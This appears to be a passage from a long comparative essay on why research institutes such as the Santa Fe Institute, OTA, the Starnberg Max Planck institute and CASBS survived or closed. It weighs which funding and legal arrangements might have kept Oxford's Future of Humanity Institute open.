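Federal money would not fill the gap. The institute spent only $803,341 of it in 2024, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 366632*, or about 5 percent of its budget. In the late 1980s, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation together gave $500,000 a year, which is more than the 2024 figure after adjusting for inflation. The institute could therefore survive losing all its federal money, but losing two or three rich trustees would be much more serious.

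### What were the donors buying?

Erik Baker, a historian at Harvard, found that the Santa Fe Institute came to depend increasingly on corporations and libertarian business leaders in the 1990s and 2000s. Companies and rich people can read the institute's papers for free, so it is not obvious why they support it. In *The ultimate think tank* (2022), Baker argued that funders can value the social world around a science as much as its ideas.

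In a 2021 interview with History of the Human Sciences, *Erik Baker on entrepreneurs, libertarians, 'philanthrocapitalists' and the Santa Fe Institute*, Baker explained that the institute's founders had expected money to follow if they brought brilliant people together. When it did not, they turned to a few corporate and philanthropic funders, and the institute narrowed its interests to complex adaptive systems, in which each part adjusts to its own surroundings and the whole becomes orderly without anyone directing it.

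Libertarians already had a similar idea in the economist Friedrich Hayek's description of markets as a "spontaneous order" that no planner could design. Baker says that libertarian donors saw the likeness and encouraged the scientists to extend their theory to firms and markets. Companies in the 1990s were outsourcing work and removing layers of middle management, and the theory gave them a scientific reason for doing so. People came to Santa Fe, picked up parts of this outlook and took them back to their jobs. Baker borrows a blogger's term for such people, "SFI libertarians", who vote for Democrats but expect entrepreneurs to solve social problems.

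The institute's own account is less political. German presents Citicorp as a bank with a practical question about its losses, which suggests that Reed wanted ideas. Business money also did not create the interest in complex adaptive systems, since the institute held a two-week workshop on them in the summer of 1986, before Citicorp had paid for anything. In the Santa Fe Institute's *New gifts support SFI education and postdoctoral programs*, Ian McKinnon said he admired how the institute combined analytical rigor with a sense of the "ineffable beauty" of complex systems. But donors rarely give their less flattering motives in a press release, so his statement is weak evidence against Baker.

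German and Baker agree more than one might expect about the importance of the company of other people. Cowan summed up the institute's first ten years by saying, "People like to come here. People like to come back." Miller also pays for scholars-in-residence, who may be artists or philosophers with no mathematical training. The terms of his gift require them to offer views "complementary or orthogonal" to the institute's mission, which suggests that he wanted more than research results and did not want everyone in Santa Fe to think like a libertarian.

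Baker's argument is strongest on the economics program and the business network, but less convincing as an account of the whole institute. Li Vigni gives the backgrounds of 26 students and researchers there in 2001. Eleven were physicists and only two were economists, although some of the physicists may have been studying markets.

The institute also changed course when its ideas went out of fashion, after the dot-com bubble burst and Enron, a supposed model of the new kind of company, turned out to be a fraud. Under Samuel Bowles, an economist and former Marxist, the economics program took up behavioral science and the evolution of cooperation. The institute also began to study inequality and poverty. Baker sees this as a gentler version of the same faith in entrepreneurs. The change was easy because the institute had no permanent economics department to object.

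### Did a small budget turn the science toward computers?

The institute has never had a laboratory. Its research is mostly mathematics and computer simulation, and most of the complexity institutes that followed it work in the same way. Li Vigni asked why, since cities, cells and economies can also be studied by experiment or by talking to people. He points to the habits of physicists, a shortage of money and the objections of the neighbors. Many historians and scientists give a different reason, that complex systems simply require computers.

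The founding documents allowed for laboratories, and Gell-Mann had said that experiments would set the institute apart from IAS, but the founders could not afford to build labs. They also could not afford the large campus outside the city that some of them had in mind, so in the early 1990s they arranged to buy a house in a wealthy residential area in the hills with money that Cowan donated.

Some neighbors wrote to the local newspapers, worried about traffic and about who might buy the house if the institute failed. Some suspected that it was a government think tank. The city approved the purchase but banned student dormitories and laboratories. Bruce Abell, the institute's vice president, told officials that "the only experiments are conducted on whiteboards and computers". The institute had first gone without dormitories and laboratories because it lacked money, and the ban made that permanent.

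Li Vigni makes a good case from archival work that a lack of money ruled out experimental research. But the founders already preferred computers. One of them, Nicholas Metropolis, had supervised the building of Los Alamos's first computer, and their early meetings were partly about supercomputers. Even the $230 million plan included only $20 million for laboratories, offices and classrooms combined. With more money the institute might have done some experiments, but physicists who liked simulations would probably still have run it.

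Simulation also suited a small budget. In 2013 the institute replaced its computer cluster for $50,000, and in 2019 and 2020 it spent about 2 percent of its budget on technology. If it had built laboratories, it would have had technicians to pay and equipment to replace, and it could not have got through 2008 by renegotiating speakers' fees.

Critics thought the science suffered. In 1995 John Horgan wrote in *Scientific American* that the institute's results fell short of its rhetoric. He quoted the biologist John Maynard Smith, who had visited twice and called artificial life, one of its best-known subjects, "basically a fact-free science". The next year the institute appointed a microbiologist, Ellen Goldberg, as president, and she pressed its theorists to work with experimenters. By then it was too late to do experiments at the institute itself. In its 1996 call for postdocs, the institute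 promised special consideration to applicants who planned to do experiments or collect data, provided they did so elsewhere.

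## What do the institutes that closed or were absorbed show?

The Santa Fe Institute has lasted on a few large gifts, RAND on government contracts, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton on an endowment. People write histories of these three partly because they are still open. The three have features in common, such as a board of well-connected outsiders. Crediting the board for their survival would risk survivorship bias, because institutes that closed may have had the same sort of board.

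Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 institutes opened in the same decade and 10 are still open. Eight of those 10 had a broad board, with members from several professions, and so did 16 of the 20 that closed. One in three institutes survived both with a broad board (8 of 24) and without one (2 of 6). A broad board therefore doesn't predict survival in this example, though it could seem to help if a study looked only at the survivors.

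If instead only 4 of the 20 closed institutes had a broad board, then 8 of the 12 institutes with one survived, compared with 2 of the 18 without, and the board looks well worth copying. The facts about the survivors are the same in both cases, so studying survivors alone could not show which case is true.

Age causes a related problem, because institutes gain some features by surviving. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton took 95 years to reach an endowment of $1.26 billion, and RAND had one main customer for its first twenty years. It is fairer to compare what institutes had when they were young or when they got into trouble.

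### Congress stops paying for its own think tank

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an agency of Congress and, like RAND, wrote studies for one part of the government. Congress created it in 1972 because members were tired of relying on the executive branch's experts, who often testified in support of their own programs. OTA produced about 750 reports and papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

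The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) notes that OTA's board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party. The board set policy and could appoint or remove the director, but Congress controlled the money through a yearly vote. It gave OTA $2 million at the start and $21.3 million in fiscal 1995.

By then Republicans controlled Congress and wanted a smaller government. Representative Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee on Congress's own spending, said other agencies "do the same thing as OTA", but he also called OTA's service invaluable and admitted it had done a good job. *Congress’ Own ‘Think Tank’ Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (Los Angeles Times, October 1995) reported that Congress had closed the office and eliminated all 200 jobs to save $22 million a year.

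Senator Jim Sasser had already passed on the complaint about duplication from colleagues in 1979, when his own party, the Democrats, controlled Congress. Other critics said that OTA's reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision. Conservatives also resented a study that doubted President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, and Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". RAND had also annoyed its sponsor, but it had only one to satisfy, while OTA had to satisfy both parties in both houses.

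OTA had defenders in both parties, and they came fairly close to saving some of it. Henry Hyde, a Republican, backed an amendment to cut OTA's budget to $15 million and move its work to the Congressional Research Service. *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), by COSSA, a group that lobbies for the social sciences, reported that the House voted for the amendment. The Congressional Research Service's history says the amendment failed, but it also quotes a Senate report saying the House adopted it, so it very probably passed. In the Senate, a separate attempt to rescue OTA lost 54 to 45. Negotiators from the two houses then agreed to close it.

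Later events count against the charge that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. In 2001 Congress began paying the General Accounting Office, one of the agencies that Packard thought could already do the job, to carry out technology assessments. The agency had produced 16 by 2019, when it was planning to expand a new science office from 49 analysts to 140. Congress would probably not have needed to build this capacity if OTA's work had already been available elsewhere.

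OTA could not look for other customers the way RAND's trustees did in 1966, because the law allowed it to begin a study only at the request of a congressional committee, its board, or its director in consultation with the board. Congress never repealed that law, so OTA still exists on paper, without money, staff or a board. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final budget left the money out. FHI, by contrast, had money but was not a legal entity of its own.

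### The institute built around Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker

Of the closed institutes, the one in Starnberg, near Munich, studied the subject closest to FHI's. Its founder, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project and later campaigned against nuclear weapons. In 1967 he proposed an institute to study the dangers created by science, including nuclear war, and the unintended side effects of technology. The historian Leendertz (2015) traces the institute from this proposal to its closure in *Die Politik der Entpolitisierung*.

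The institute belonged to the Max Planck Society, a large German research organization that traditionally designs an institute around one eminent scientist. The Society's Senate approved it in November 1968 by 17 votes to 5 (Leendertz 2014, in *Medialisierung der Wissenschaft*). Weizsäcker first had to drop his plan for advising politicians and his estimate of up to sixty permanent scientists. Executives of the chemical companies BASF and Hoechst on the Society's governing bodies opposed the institute to the end. Even supporters had doubts, and from the beginning the Society considered closing the institute once Weizsäcker retired, which he did in 1980.

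West Germans in the 1960s often complained that they had no RAND, and Weizsäcker's proposal cited American examples. But he did not want to do research for sponsors. He hoped to influence politics indirectly, by changing how people thought. This left the institute free to choose its subjects, but no ministry or company needed its reports enough to argue for keeping it open.

In 1971 the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who was well known on the left, joined as second director. The Senate approved him by secret ballot, 14 to 6 with three abstentions, and approved every other appointment at that meeting unanimously. From then on, the press and the Society's own committees judged the institute largely by its politics.

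The directors saw that Weizsäcker's retirement could endanger the institute. In 1975 they asked for a third director, an economist, partly to make the institute harder to close. The Society refused in 1976. Its reviewers thought the institute was already at risk of splitting into unrelated groups, and a member of its governing council later said the candidate had been too far to the left.

In 1979 the Senate decided to close Weizsäcker's half of the institute. It wanted Ralf Dahrendorf, the director of the London School of Economics, to run what remained with Habermas. Dahrendorf declined, as did the sociologist Wolfgang Schluchter later, but the psychologist Franz Weinert accepted. Habermas resigned in April 1981. In 1979 the University of Munich had refused him an honorary professorship for the second time, mainly because of his politics. Four of Weizsäcker's researchers were suing over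 their dismissals, and Habermas expected them to win but could not imagine working with them.

Weinert was now the only director. He told the Society that the staff's morale was ruined and that good researchers would no longer come, and in May 1981 the Society voted to close the institute.

Supporters suspected that the Society wanted to silence critical scientists. Leendertz finds plenty of politics in the decisions, but she also thinks the program was too broad and that many researchers struggled with subjects outside their training. The Society seems to have objected to this institute more than to social science. It then created a new institute in Munich for Weinert and opened another in Cologne in 1985 under the sociologist Renate Mayntz, who belonged to no political camp and promised basic research.

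Princeton also lost a director in a quarrel in 1939 and had a public fight over another in 1973. Its trustees oversaw only one institute, so they found a new director, whereas the Max Planck Society had about fifty institutes and could spend the money on a different one.

### A center that chose to join its neighbor

The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS) opened on Stanford's grounds in 1954 with funding from the Ford Foundation. It brought social scientists together for a year to write and talk. The part of the foundation that set it up closed in 1957, according to Empire ADC's *Ford Foundation records, Behavioral Sciences Division, Office Files of Bernard Berelson, 1951-1966*. CASBS had an endowment and its own board of directors, and it remained an independent center for another half century.

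But the endowment was never very large, and in 2008 most of it still came from the original Ford grant. In Social Science Space's *A Pioneering Behavioral Science Think Tank at the Crossroads* (2014), Margaret Levi, a political scientist who became director that year, explained why raising money was hard. When she told donors that CASBS gave professors a year to do great work, most replied, "Isn't that what they're supposed to do anyway?" Former fellows include 22 Nobel laureates, but Levi admitted that it is very hard to prove that any one book would not have existed without the center. She made an exception for one she had co-written there. Princeton's value is just as hard to prove, but it had rich trustees who did not ask for proof.

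In January 2007 CASBS received $10 million for its endowment, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences* (2007). At a payout rate of 5 percent, this would provide only $500,000 a year. CASBS merged with Stanford in early 2008. Social Science Space lists the merger among several changes made while Levi chaired the board from 2007 to 2009, along with finding new income and letting people apply for fellowships. This suggests that the board was short of money and acted before a crisis, though the account comes mainly from Levi, who favored changing the center.

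CASBS was slow to integrate. The Hewlett Foundation's *Stanford University* (2009), a notice of a small grant for a strategic plan, described the center as still working out how to fit into the university almost two years later. But the center kept a board and a director, and it reported to Stanford's dean of research, who is responsible for institutes across the university, rather than to a single department. While Levi was director, the Ford Foundation resumed core funding for a year, and CASBS announced a provisional agreement for two more years. CASBS gave up its independence but continued its work, so it does not belong with the closures.

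### The closure at University College London

University College London opened its Institute of Advanced Studies in 2015. The institute had several dozen fellows, a handful of permanent academics and administrators, and more than 20 research centers and networks with members from every faculty. In February 2026 it announced its closure, saying that it "in its current form is not sustainable", Times Higher Education reported.

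That explanation is thin because the report gives no figures for costs or income, so outsiders cannot tell whether the institute was losing money or UCL preferred to spend the money elsewhere. *UCL to close progressive Institute of Advanced Studies* (Wright, 2026) reports that members think the closure reflects the low value universities now place on the humanities and social sciences. Academics who asked for a clear reason had not received one when The New Feminist published *Academics fear quiet closure of UCL research centre*. The New Feminist is a small outlet sympathetic to the institute, but UCL's published wording supports the academics' complaint.

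The institute relied mostly on visitors and temporary fellows, much as Santa Fe does, and had few permanent salaries to pay. An institute staffed this way is easier to shrink in a bad year, but it is also easier to close, because the university has few posts to end or move.

### The seven institutes compared

| Institute | Legal form | Main funder | How long it paid | Who decided | Outcome and stated reason |
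|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Independent nonprofit | Its founders, through an endowment | Since 1930 | Its trustees | Open |
| RAND | Independent nonprofit since 1948 | The Air Force, later many federal agencies | Since 1946 | Its trustees | Open |
| Santa Fe | Independent nonprofit | Private donors, with federal agencies and Citicorp early on | Since 1984 | Its trustees | Open |
| CASBS | Independent until 2008, then part of Stanford | Ford Foundation, through a small endowment | 54 years before the merger | Apparently its board and Stanford | Absorbed in 2008; short of money, by Levi's account |
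| OTA | Agency of Congress | Congress, year by year | 22 years | Congress | Closed in 1995; duplicated other agencies |
| Starnberg | Part of the Max Planck Society | The Society | 11 years | The Society | Closed in 1981; staff and reputation damaged beyond repair |
| UCL institute | Part of UCL | Probably UCL | 11 years | UCL | Due to close in July 2026; "not sustainable" |

Congress, the Max Planck Society and UCL each had many other things to pay for, and each closed the institute it controlled. None of the four institutes with their own trustees or directors shut down, although CASBS stopped being independent. The clearest difference, then, is that a larger body controlled each institute that closed.

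However, the list contains no independent institute that simply ran out of money, although some small nonprofits must end that way. In 1986 Santa Fe could pay its new fundraiser for only a few months, and it might have closed with a little less luck. Closures of agencies and university units leave debates, press statements and archives, while a failed charity may leave little more than a last tax return, so the table would look the same even if twenty independent institutes had failed for each one that became famous. The table is therefore fair evidence that a parent body can be dangerous, but it barely helps in judging whether independence is safe.

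Some of the institutes that survived also began with a single funder. RAND began with the Air Force, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with one brother and sister. The survivors could add other funders later because their trustees could sign contracts and accept gifts without a parent organization's permission. OTA could not sell its studies to anyone but Congress, and Weizsäcker had ruled out working for sponsors. CASBS was free to look for new money but found little until 2007.

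Several other features appear on both sides:

- **Famous researchers.** Starnberg had Habermas, who finished his best-known book there, *The Theory of Communicative Action*, and CASBS had its Nobel laureates.
- **Praise for the work.** Packard praised OTA while he was closing it.
- **A broad board.** OTA's was more balanced than RAND's, which was full of scientists and executives close to military research.
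- **Visitors in place of permanent professors.** Santa Fe, CASBS and the UCL institute all relied on them.
- **An endowment.** Princeton and CASBS both had one, and the difference was its size.

### How much of this could be luck?

With seven cases, a feature can match the survivors perfectly by accident. There are 35 ways to choose three institutes out of seven, so an irrelevant feature that three of them share has a 1 in 35 chance of matching exactly Princeton, RAND and Santa Fe. But anyone comparing institutes will look at many features. If 20 irrelevant features are each shared by three of the seven at random, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 44 percent.

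A better test would start with every institute founded in some period, record its legal form and funding in its first years, and then see which ones lasted. The Max Planck Society's figures are useful because they include the institutes that closed. Leendertz reports that between 1972 and 1984 the Society closed 20 departments and institutes and moved about 550 of its roughly 10,000 posts to other work. The Society was growing more slowly than before, so it could start new institutes mainly by closing old ones or changing their subjects. It had 49 institutes in 1970, 45 in 1975 and 54 in 1985. Closures often came when a director left, so it was not unusual that Starnberg was at risk when Weizsäcker retired.

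These figures put a rough ceiling of about 3.5 percent on the yearly risk of closure for the Society's institutes, which is what the rate would have been if all 20 closures had been whole institutes, out of an average of about 48. If every institute faced that risk every year, about one in six would last fifty years even with no special feature protecting it. At 2 percent a year, more than one in three would. The risk for a small private institute could be much higher, since it has no large organization to pay its bills while it looks for a new director.

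## Would any of these arrangements have kept the Oxford centers open?

The Faculty of Philosophy was able to close the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) because it controlled the institute's appointments. People who knew FHI also blame the faculty's small administrative office, its quarrels with the institute, and Nick Bostrom's management. To keep FHI open, an arrangement would have had to remove one of these causes or help the institute outlast it.

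The older institutes suggest five arrangements: a separate legal entity, an endowment, long-term core funding, many funders, and a mostly external faculty. Only a separate legal entity would have ended the Oxford faculty's control of hiring. Bostrom chaired a charity outside the university from 2020, but FHI never moved into it.

### A separate legal entity

An independent FHI would have employed its own researchers, so the faculty could not have frozen its hiring or let its contracts lapse. It could have paid for as many administrators as it needed. It would also have been free of Oxford's appointment rules, which slowed hiring. Sandberg wrote that the demand for a conventional academic background sometimes practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

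An independent institute's trustees could have hired a manager to work beside Bostrom, or replaced him, though independence would not have made him better at delegating. They could also have named an acting director in January 2023. When Oxford suspended him, his staff could not find out what would happen to the institute.

Money was probably not the obstacle, even if Oxford had kept all the money it already held. Open Philanthropy recommended about £3.7 million (at $1.30 to the pound) in new grants for FHI's early-career programs in 2020 and 2021. Assuming a post costs £80,000 a year, including pension and office space, that would have paid 15 people for three years. Open Philanthropy would have had to agree to a new recipient, but it had already paid some of FHI's administrative costs through an outside charity.

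The new institute would also have needed working capital. Three months' costs come to £300,000 for 15 people, or £800,000 for the 40 that FHI had at its peak. The institute would have had to rent an office, run a payroll and take legal responsibility for its staff. FHI's own administrators could have done much of this work, since they already spent their days getting contracts and grants through the university.

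Separation might have suited the faculty too. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter sympathized with Oxford, saying FHI had blurred the line between scientific inquiry and activism and citing a paper that proposed a national institute for biological security. Another replied that social scientists make policy proposals all the time, many of them far more controversial. The reply seems right about that paper, but a faculty that dislikes a group's work still has a reason to let the group leave, much as Douglas Aircraft had a reason to let RAND go.

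### The exits that FHI's staff considered

Ough found that senior staff discussed several ways to rescue the institute in its last years, but none succeeded. The mildest would have kept FHI in the faculty, with Bostrom still directing the research and a chief executive taking over management. This would have addressed the main complaint in Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter. It also fits Sandberg's view that FHI outgrew its informal early structure and did not replace it well.

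A chief executive would have cost one senior salary, far less than any other plan. But Oxford would have had to employ this person, so FHI would have needed the faculty's permission to hire from outside during the freeze. The chief executive would also have had no more authority over appointments than Bostrom did. The plan would have had a better chance in 2018, when FHI could still hire and the relationship with the faculty was worth repairing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's partial success as administrator some years earlier suggests the right person could have helped.

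Staff also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, which govern themselves and employ their own staff. A college could have taken on FHI's researchers without going through the faculty, and FHI would have kept its connection with Oxford. This might have been the best of the plans, but the college's fellows would have become responsible for an institute that relied mainly on one donor and was on bad terms with some of their colleagues. Ough does not name a college or say how far the idea got.

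FHI held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. Science departments are used to employing researchers on short contracts with outside money, and by then FHI employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. FHI's staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the plan, though no published document confirms this. Even if the transfer had gone through, FHI would have depended on the goodwill of another faculty, which could have imposed its own freeze.

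FHI also tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to tell the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, that FHI should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received. To Oxford it may have looked like a donor telling a university how to govern itself. Open Philanthropy also had limited leverage. Even the £13.3 million it pledged in 2018 was less than a fifth of what James Martin had given Oxford in 2005, and it kept making grants through the university after the freeze, so Oxford had little reason to think it would lose the money.

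The university gave the problem some attention. Another commenter in the same forum discussion had been consulted in a review of FHI's position within Oxford and its options. The review took place before the controversy over Bostrom's old email, and the commenter wrote that the relationship was already "highly dysfunctional". Nobody seems to have published the review's conclusions.

The last option was for the whole institute to leave the university, as its AI governance team did in 2021. This was the only plan that would have ended the faculty's control, but it had little support inside FHI because staff did not want to give up their valuable association with Oxford.

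### The Future of Humanity Foundation

FHI already had a legal entity outside the university that it might have moved into. The Future of Humanity Foundation became a company on 25 March 2020 and a registered charity that November, according to *Future of Humanity Foundation*, its entry in the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales. Its purpose was to advance education by supporting FHI's work at Oxford and other projects on humanity's long-term survival. It could make grants and do research itself. The founders set up the company months before the hiring freeze, which Ough dates to late 2020, so they probably weren't responding to it.

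Bostrom chaired the board of five trustees. The others were Tanya Singh, who then worked for him at FHI; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who sometimes visited the institute; Nick Beckstead, a co-author of one of FHI's policy reports; and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. They knew FHI's work and could probably have acted quickly. But the board would have been badly placed to judge Bostrom's management, since he was its chair and Singh worked for him.

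The Foundation stayed very small. In the year to March 2022 it took in £270,351 and spent £72,821, according to the Charity Commission. At £80,000 a post, its income would have paid for three researchers, but it spent less than the cost of one.

The Foundation did not make FHI independent because the staff and the large grants stayed with Oxford. Any gift from the Foundation to FHI would have needed the faculty's approval, like other gifts, during a ban on fundraising. The Foundation could have hired researchers directly, but they would not have had Oxford posts. When RAND became independent, it too was an empty nonprofit corporation, but the Air Force's contract moved to it within six months.

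The Foundation would have been most useful for projects that Oxford could not handle, such as Jan Kulveit's forecasting project. A charity could have taken the gift that Oxford found too difficult to accept and paid his software engineers directly. But Kulveit wanted to warn countries about a possible second wave of Covid-19, and the Foundation became a charity only in November 2020, after the second wave had reached Britain.

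The Foundation has filed no accounts since those for the year to March 2022, and by August 2025 the next set was 574 days late. Open Charities' *Future of Humanity Foundation*, a copy of the register from May 2026, still listed the same five trustees and no newer figures. The Foundation therefore still exists legally, although the institute it was meant to support has closed.

### What would FHI have lost by leaving Oxford?

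Oxford helped FHI recruit. The institute offered temporary contracts in an ugly office building, and Oxford's name must have partly made up for these drawbacks. From 2018 FHI also funded doctoral students in subjects as far apart as law, clinical medicine and zoology. An outside institute could have funded them too, but only the university could have admitted them and awarded their degrees.

Oxford's ability to sponsor visas was another advantage. A British employer needs a government license to sponsor most foreign workers, and a new institute would have had to apply for its own before it could recruit widely. Bostrom and Sandberg had both come from Sweden, but in January 2021 newcomers from the European Union lost their automatic right to work in Britain, which made a license more important.

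Academic funders also prefer applicants with a track record and a clear disciplinary home, as Sandberg noted, and FHI began with neither. Being part of Oxford partly made up for this and also brought FHI help from other Oxford groups. The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics helped FHI get started and shared offices with it for years, and the Oxford Martin School supported its policy work.

A large university can also shelter strange work. Bostrom's 2018 poem about FHI describes Oxford as slow and full of rules, but with "spaces and hiding places" where something unusual can grow. In the LessWrong forum discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a commenter compared FHI to a colorful fish that outgrew the small hole where it sheltered, and then had to either live exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and annoy the neighbors.

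These benefits were largest when FHI was small and unknown. In 2006 three researchers needed few contracts from the faculty, and few people would have listened to them without the Oxford name. By 2019 FHI had about 40 people to hire and pay, and Bostrom had written a bestseller and addressed the United Nations. By then he needed the name less, and the faculty's slowness hindered him more. Younger researchers may have seen it differently, since they still had reputations to make.

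Bostrom's regret about not closing FHI in 2019 or 2020 fits this pattern. He told Ough that the faculty was by then introducing new rules and procedures to "throw sand into the gears". But closing without a successor would have been a mistake. In 2020 FHI's researchers set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which advised several governments and reached 10,000 users a day, and their colleague Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk. Leaving with the staff and taking future grants elsewhere would have made more sense, though few directors would have done this in 2019, with record funding and a full office.

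### The £13.3 million as an endowment

If Open Philanthropy had paid the whole £13.3 million in 2018 as an endowment, a 4 percent payout would have yielded £532,000 a year, enough for six or seven posts at £80,000. FHI received under £400,000 a year on average between 2005 and 2016, so the gift could have paid for something close to the early institute indefinitely, but not for the 40-person institute of 2019.

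An institute can also spend its capital slowly. The table assumes that investments earn 4 percent a year after fees and inflation, and that every post costs £80,000 in constant prices.

| Number of staff | Yearly cost | How long £13.3m would last |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | £3.2m | Under 5 years |
| 20 | £1.6m | About 10 years |
| 10 | £0.8m | About 28 years |
| 6 or 7 | £0.53m | Indefinitely |

The money would have supported a staff of ten for longer than the 19 years that FHI existed. But Open Philanthropy tied part of the grant to hiring, so it wanted FHI to grow soon. An endowment would have required Open Philanthropy to drop that condition and Bostrom to give up most of the growth.

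An endowment would not have lifted the freeze if Oxford had held the capital. The income would have gone into the university's accounts, and the faculty would still have decided whether FHI could advertise a job. FHI already had money it could not spend, and the endowment's £532,000 a year would have added to it.

But if FHI had used the money to endow permanent posts and filled them before 2020, a hiring freeze would not have removed anyone, and five or six researchers might still be there. They would have had to satisfy the faculty's appointment panels, and Oxford could still have closed the institute and moved them into the faculty. Bostrom also disliked permanent posts of this kind because he wanted to change subjects quickly. He told Ough that the faculty hires someone to teach ancient philosophy and then, 40 years later, hires someone else to teach it.

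If an outside charity had held the capital, it could have hired people without the faculty's approval. That independence would have removed the hiring freeze, while the endowment would only have given the charity more time to find other money.

### Longer grants and more funders

FHI already had substantial core funding. Sandberg described Open Philanthropy's money as generous and unrestricted, and he concluded from FHI's history that long-term, loosely restricted funding is worth more than a large sum. Ten years of flexible money from 2006 would have let FHI's first researchers spend more time on existential risk. But in 2020, a longer grant would not have stopped the faculty from refusing appointments.

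Open Philanthropy could have helped more by writing into the 2018 grant that unspent money would follow the team if it left Oxford. The European Research Council, which funded one of FHI's projects, already lets researchers take their grants to a new host. The clause would have cost the funder nothing, and Open Philanthropy was in a good position to ask for it before Oxford had the money. It would have made leaving easier but would not have stopped a faculty that wanted FHI gone.

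FHI's funding was also concentrated. By July 2022 it had received over $20 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This was a danger, but it did not close the institute, because the main funder never left. The faculty's ban on fundraising applied to other donors as well.

More funders might even have made things worse, because each grant needed its own agreement and account, and the faculty's office was already short of capacity. But more academic grants might have improved the faculty's opinion of FHI by requiring more journal papers. FHI had won one from the European Research Council, so it could probably have won others, but it would have had to accept the funders' conditions on what to study.

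### Could FHI have relied on outside researchers?

The Santa Fe Institute pays few of its affiliated researchers. A hiring freeze would have done little harm to an FHI organized the same way, because researchers with jobs elsewhere do not need the faculty to renew their contracts. FHI had some researchers like this, including the economist Robin Hanson, and called them research associates.

But a network provides much less research time than its size suggests. If 100 outside researchers had each come for two weeks a year, they would have spent 200 weeks a year at FHI, about as much as four or five full-time researchers. They would also have brought their own subjects. FHI had little trouble attracting applicants, but Sandberg recalled that they were often too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. This is why FHI started the two-year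 Research Scholars Programme.

Santa Fe's model also depended on universities that already employed people in its fields. Hardly any universities employed people to study existential risk in 2005, so FHI had to pay its researchers itself. By 2018 there were other centers and more researchers to invite, so a mixed model with a small staff and many associates would have been possible. It would have been cheaper and would have survived the freeze better, but it would have produced fewer long projects like *Superintelligence*, which took Bostrom about five years. Oxford could still have closed the center, as University College London is closing its own institute of fellows and visitors.

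### The Global Priorities Institute

The same test gives no clear answer for the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), because nobody has published a reason for its closure in July 2025. If it ran out of money, an endowment or more funders might have saved it. If the faculty withdrew its support, becoming a separate legal entity might have. If nobody suitable wanted to run it, none of the five arrangements would have been enough, although secure funding might have made the job more attractive.

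The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) already had some of these arrangements. Some of Open Philanthropy's support reached it through a charity outside Oxford, and it lists papers by many outside contributors, including research affiliates and other scholars who published in its working paper series. These people still have their own jobs and can continue their work, so GPI's closure may have set research back less than FHI's did. But its links with them were not enough to keep GPI open.

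GPI's closure also weakens the argument that FHI would have survived if it had been more tactful with the faculty. GPI got on much better with the same faculty but closed only 15 months after FHI. A more tactful FHI might have avoided the freeze and still closed in 2025 for whatever reason GPI did.

### How far can these answers be trusted?

A legally separate FHI would not have closed in the way it did, because a faculty cannot freeze hiring at an institute it does not control. It is much harder to say whether FHI would still be open, because independence would have exposed it to other dangers.

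Ough reports that in the summer of 2022, FHI staff were among the people who traveled between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried was planning large donations. The freeze on fundraising made it hard for FHI to take his money. An independent FHI could have accepted a large gift, hired people with it, and then had to dismiss them when his business collapsed that autumn. A few months later, its trustees would have had to deal with Bostrom's email, and donors might have left over it.

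If an independent FHI had faced a constant 5 percent risk of closing each year, it would have had about a 74 percent chance of surviving from the end of 2020 to the end of 2026. At a 15 percent annual risk, its chance would have been about 38 percent. Nobody has counted the failures among small research charities well enough to say which risk is closer to the truth, so "probably still open" and "probably closed by now" are both defensible.

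Ord's remark that FHI's closure was overdetermined raises another doubt, since removing one cause would not have helped if another was enough to close the institute. But several of the apparent causes were effects of the freeze. Researchers left partly because FHI could not replace their colleagues or renew their posts, and their departures left fewer people to defend the institute. The other causes, mainly Bostrom's management and the quarrels with the faculty, would probably have done less damage to an institute with its own trustees.

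FHI and GPI are also closer to one case than two, because they belonged to the same faculty and shared a major funder. A member quoted in Sandberg's report doubted that copying FHI's structure would reproduce it, because it had depended on a few rare people and their way of working. If that is right, a better legal form could have kept FHI open in name while those people went elsewhere.

Almost all the evidence comes from FHI's side. The faculty's minutes and letters from 2018 to 2020 might show that the faculty would have been content with a smaller institute and a competent manager. If so, the simple plan of appointing a chief executive would have been worth trying before anyone left Oxford. If they show that the faculty had already decided to get rid of FHI, leaving in 2019 was probably the institute's best chance of surviving.

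## What happened when AI-risk organizations adopted these arrangements?

FHI never left Oxford, but its AI governance team did. AI-risk centers elsewhere have had an endowed professorship, a ten-year grant or a home inside an older institute. Those centers were all still open in 2026, but their arrangements are recent, and the same few donors fund much of the work.

### GovAI leaves the university

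The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started at Yale in 2016 and became an Oxford center, part of FHI, in 2018. Its connection to Oxford ended three years later because its director, Allan Dafoe, was offered a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to GovAI's account on the Effective Altruism Forum, the university said that he could not hold both jobs and that GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his holding both.

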